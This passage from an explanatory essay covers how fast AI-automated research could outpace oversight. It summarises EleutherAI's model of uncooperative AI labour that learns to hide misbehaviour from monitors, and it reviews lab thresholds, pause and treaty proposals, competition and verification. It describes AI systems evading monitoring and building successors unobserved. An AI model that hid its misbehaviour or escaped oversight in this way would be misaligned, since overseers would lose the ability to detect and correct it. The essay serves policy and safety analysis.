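where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and e is the accumulated stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice. Uncooperative AI adds to e, but so does automation itself, because larger and faster systems fail in new ways. If m stays the same while companies automate more of their work, O falls even without any deliberate evasion.

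The model starts with 5 per cent of AI labour in the uncooperative pool. Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, that share eventually settles at about 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, though it admits the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Timing in the model depends on how much AI contributes to development. At "parity", AI labour makes development twice as fast as it would be with people alone. If METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is right, Anthropic may be close to parity now. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after parity.

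EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different assumptions. Among the runs that ended with more than 20 per cent uncooperative labour, the median run passed that level about 1.4 years after parity. A response that takes three and a half months would then have to begin within 13 months of parity. The fastest quarter of these runs passed 20 per cent within about five months of parity, which would leave six weeks at most to begin the response. The fastest tenth passed it at around parity, so the response would have to begin before then.

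The observed rate of misbehaviour only roughly indicates which path people are on. Overall, 35 per cent of the runs end well. The share is 60 per cent among runs where the observed rate at parity is no higher than today's, and 29 per cent where it is higher. Measuring when AI labour is five times the parity level separates the cases better, at 79 and 22 per cent. But at the growth rate EleutherAI assumes, that measurement comes almost a year after parity, long after the fastest quarter of the bad runs have passed 20 per cent.

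In this model, a good record never proves safety, because every good path has a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's. A sudden deterioration is easier to see than a gradual one because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so observed misbehaviour rises before it falls. A gradual decline may not show this rise.

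On the central assumptions, about three times as much monitoring effort keeps the uncooperative share below 10 per cent. Developers could get the same result by fixing known problems about six times as fast, but even extremely fast fixing would only bring the share down to about 8 per cent, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

The dates deserve little confidence because several of the most important inputs rest on weak evidence, and the model treats all misbehaviour as if it tended to reproduce itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5 per cent. Even a share of 20 per cent would not be a takeover. The finding that people gain certainty slowly is more robust, since it depends more on how monitoring works than on any particular date. EleutherAI also finds no single event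 that decides the outcome, which is a problem for any policy that takes effect only after such an event.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's policy has two alternative triggers for automated research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. For the second trigger, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change and that progress will accelerate further. If computing power and better algorithms together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would give an 81-fold gain.

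In the growth model at p = 1.5, the percentage growth rate doubles after six months, when A reaches 4. If the company noticed at once, it would have about two months before the response had to begin. At p = 1 the growth rate never doubles, so only the first trigger could apply. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, which could give it more time.

Anthropic has now used this provision. In a share-sale filing on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A document dated the day before had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

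It is debatable whether this was early or late. METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. If they had, 118 days passed before the company said so, which is longer than the whole response took in the example above.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Besides the tighter security and monitoring mentioned earlier, it plans to assess its models' alignment and publish a risk report that at least one outsider has reviewed. Anthropic also says what the whole industry should do, including making a strong argument that the industry's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't.

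OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two capability levels. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The second rule matters more for bootstrapping, because an AI could build its successor on the company's own computers without being released.

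The framework leaves much of that rule undefined. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that one criterion, a "superhuman research-scientist", is too vague, since AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

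OpenAI has some experience applying its Critical level, though for hacking rather than self-improvement. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach that level. OpenAI said this had made its work on monitoring and containment during training more urgent. In another post, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, within a day of reaching that conclusion. So a company can notice a threshold during development and tell the public quickly. But OpenAI released Astra just over two weeks after the August announcement, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), so any response that had to come before release needed to be nearly ready.

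Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, starts from a different danger, that of people misusing models that speed up AI progress. Protecting models against theft and controlling who has access to them would address that danger, but would do less about a misaligned model that the company itself had chosen to run.

### Four proposals and when they would bind

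*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and proposes safeguards for developers to have ready before each of two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If AI doubles the pace of research, giving it up would halve that pace. Losing half the staff would probably slow research less, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. On METR's estimate, Anthropic may therefore have passed the first threshold already. The paper proposes that, by this threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and be able to detect agents that start unauthorised training runs.

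The second threshold is close to the definition of a bootstrap-capable system. An AI reaches it if it could quickly, for example within a year, acquire the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. It must be able to do so with the help of only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should be promptly reporting catastrophic risks to their governments and should be able to stop outsiders and the AI from stealing the software.

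These recommendations would take effect early enough if developers followed them, but they are not binding. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* also estimates that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. A developer that began when the paper appeared would finish preparing them in 2027 at the earliest, the year Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to limit AI development before dangerous capabilities appear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would cover new models comparable to some that companies have already built, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 ×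 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

Anthropic's proposal is less definite. It wants the world to have the option of pausing AI development, and it keeps such an option for itself. Its policy commits it to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own safeguards are worse. In any other situation, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

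Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now and act as evidence emerges. The first step would be standard reports on how far each company has automated its research, how fast its AI is improving and how it supervises internal systems. Governments would also develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and could limit how much capability may rise in a given period. This limit would be similar to an approved capability level, but it would regulate the speed of the rise and would not need to define a safe stopping point.

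| Proposal | When it would take effect | What it would do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations* | Before AI automates most of a company's research, and before AI can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities | Improve monitoring, disclosure and security | Nobody |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Once countries adopt it, whatever AI can do by then | Ban large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China |
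| Option to pause, as in the policy of Anthropic | When the company chooses, or when its conditions about rivals hold | Delay the company's own development and deployment | Anthropic |
| Preparations by Chan and colleagues | Reporting first, then limits as evidence emerges | Inform governments and let them slow or pause automated research | Governments, once they have the powers |

The proposals speed up different parts of the response. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* mainly speeds up detection. Chan and colleagues would speed up detection through reporting and the decision through advance planning, but someone would still have to recognise the evidence and act on it. Anthropic could decide in an afternoon, but only about its own models. Under the treaty, countries would decide before any dangerous rise in capability began, and inspectors would only have to catch violations. The treaty would offer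 the most protection against a short bootstrapping time, if countries adopted it soon enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

### Competition

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. When it dropped that commitment in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

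Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This supports Anthropic's argument against a long pause by one company or country. But the response in the example takes less than six months, so a leader could still halt briefly to investigate an alarming result without losing its lead.

Companies' exceptions for competition can reinforce one another. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 to allow releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. If several companies have such a clause, the first reckless release weakens the limits at all of them. Anthropic's commitments to delay have a related weakness. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither of the two conditions for delay holds, so Anthropic has not committed to delay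 in the situation where a pause may matter most.

Restraint could instead be mutual, and many of the companies now say they want this. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

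A voluntary slowdown needs every leading company to take part, and each has reason to doubt the others. Governments could require a slowdown, but they have to prepare the means first. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes 23 policy ideas that the think tank IFP calls "low-regret". They are meant to help policymakers begin to address the risks of automated AI research and to give countries more options later.

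### Verification

Mutual restraint depends on whether each side can check on the others. The treaty relies mainly on controlling chips, which Carlsmith also favours. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a group with 16 could complete a 10^22-operation run in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small secret group would therefore be slow, unless it found a much better algorithm or ran many hidden clusters together.

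Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a 10^24-operation run three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. Scher and colleagues would let countries change the thresholds and would restrict the research that produces the gains. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check what researchers are thinking about. Scher and colleagues accept that some advances in AI would make reliable verification impossible, which is one reason they want an agreement soon.

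Checking a single company should be easier, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of METR's assessment. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, also told critics that reviewers with more access are better placed to point out situations like this one, and that the company has committed to embedded outside evaluators.

A company can let inspectors see its work while keeping it secret from competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies and compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. An inspector inside the company could see a new model before release, which would speed up detection without revealing the company's methods to competitors. The inspector would also need the power to stop the work, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

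### Company self-interest

Critics doubt that a company will use an option to pause when pausing would cost it a fortune. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's promises with its value at the time. The company was worth about $4 billion when it committed to pause if necessary, and $380 billion when it removed the commitment. By the time it warned that AI might be becoming too dangerous to keep building, it was worth $965 billion and had filed to go public. The article accepts Anthropic's reasoning about competitors and does not claim that the money caused the change. It argues that this is more worrying than hypocrisy would be, because Anthropic dropped a sincere promise once keeping it became a disadvantage.

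The change may also make later promises less credible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company with announcing the change openly but argues that people had relied on the old commitment, and that breaking it makes coordination harder between companies and with governments. Anthropic answers that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company can do that, so competitors have little reason to expect Anthropic to pause.

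Another critic, Nathan Calvin, listed actions that seem to contradict Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending to speed up its own research. As thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made that were consistent with those warnings. It had delayed its model Mythos, backed California's Senate Bill 53, supported export controls and clashed with the US Department of War. thezvi agrees that these sacrifices were substantial.

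They are evidence that Anthropic will give up some money for safety, but weaker evidence that it would pause, because delaying one release costs far less than stopping research while competitors continue. Giving the decision to a government would not remove self-interest either. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers could slow every company except a favoured one. Anthropic's policy suggests that independent third parties should judge whether each developer's safety argument is good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards.
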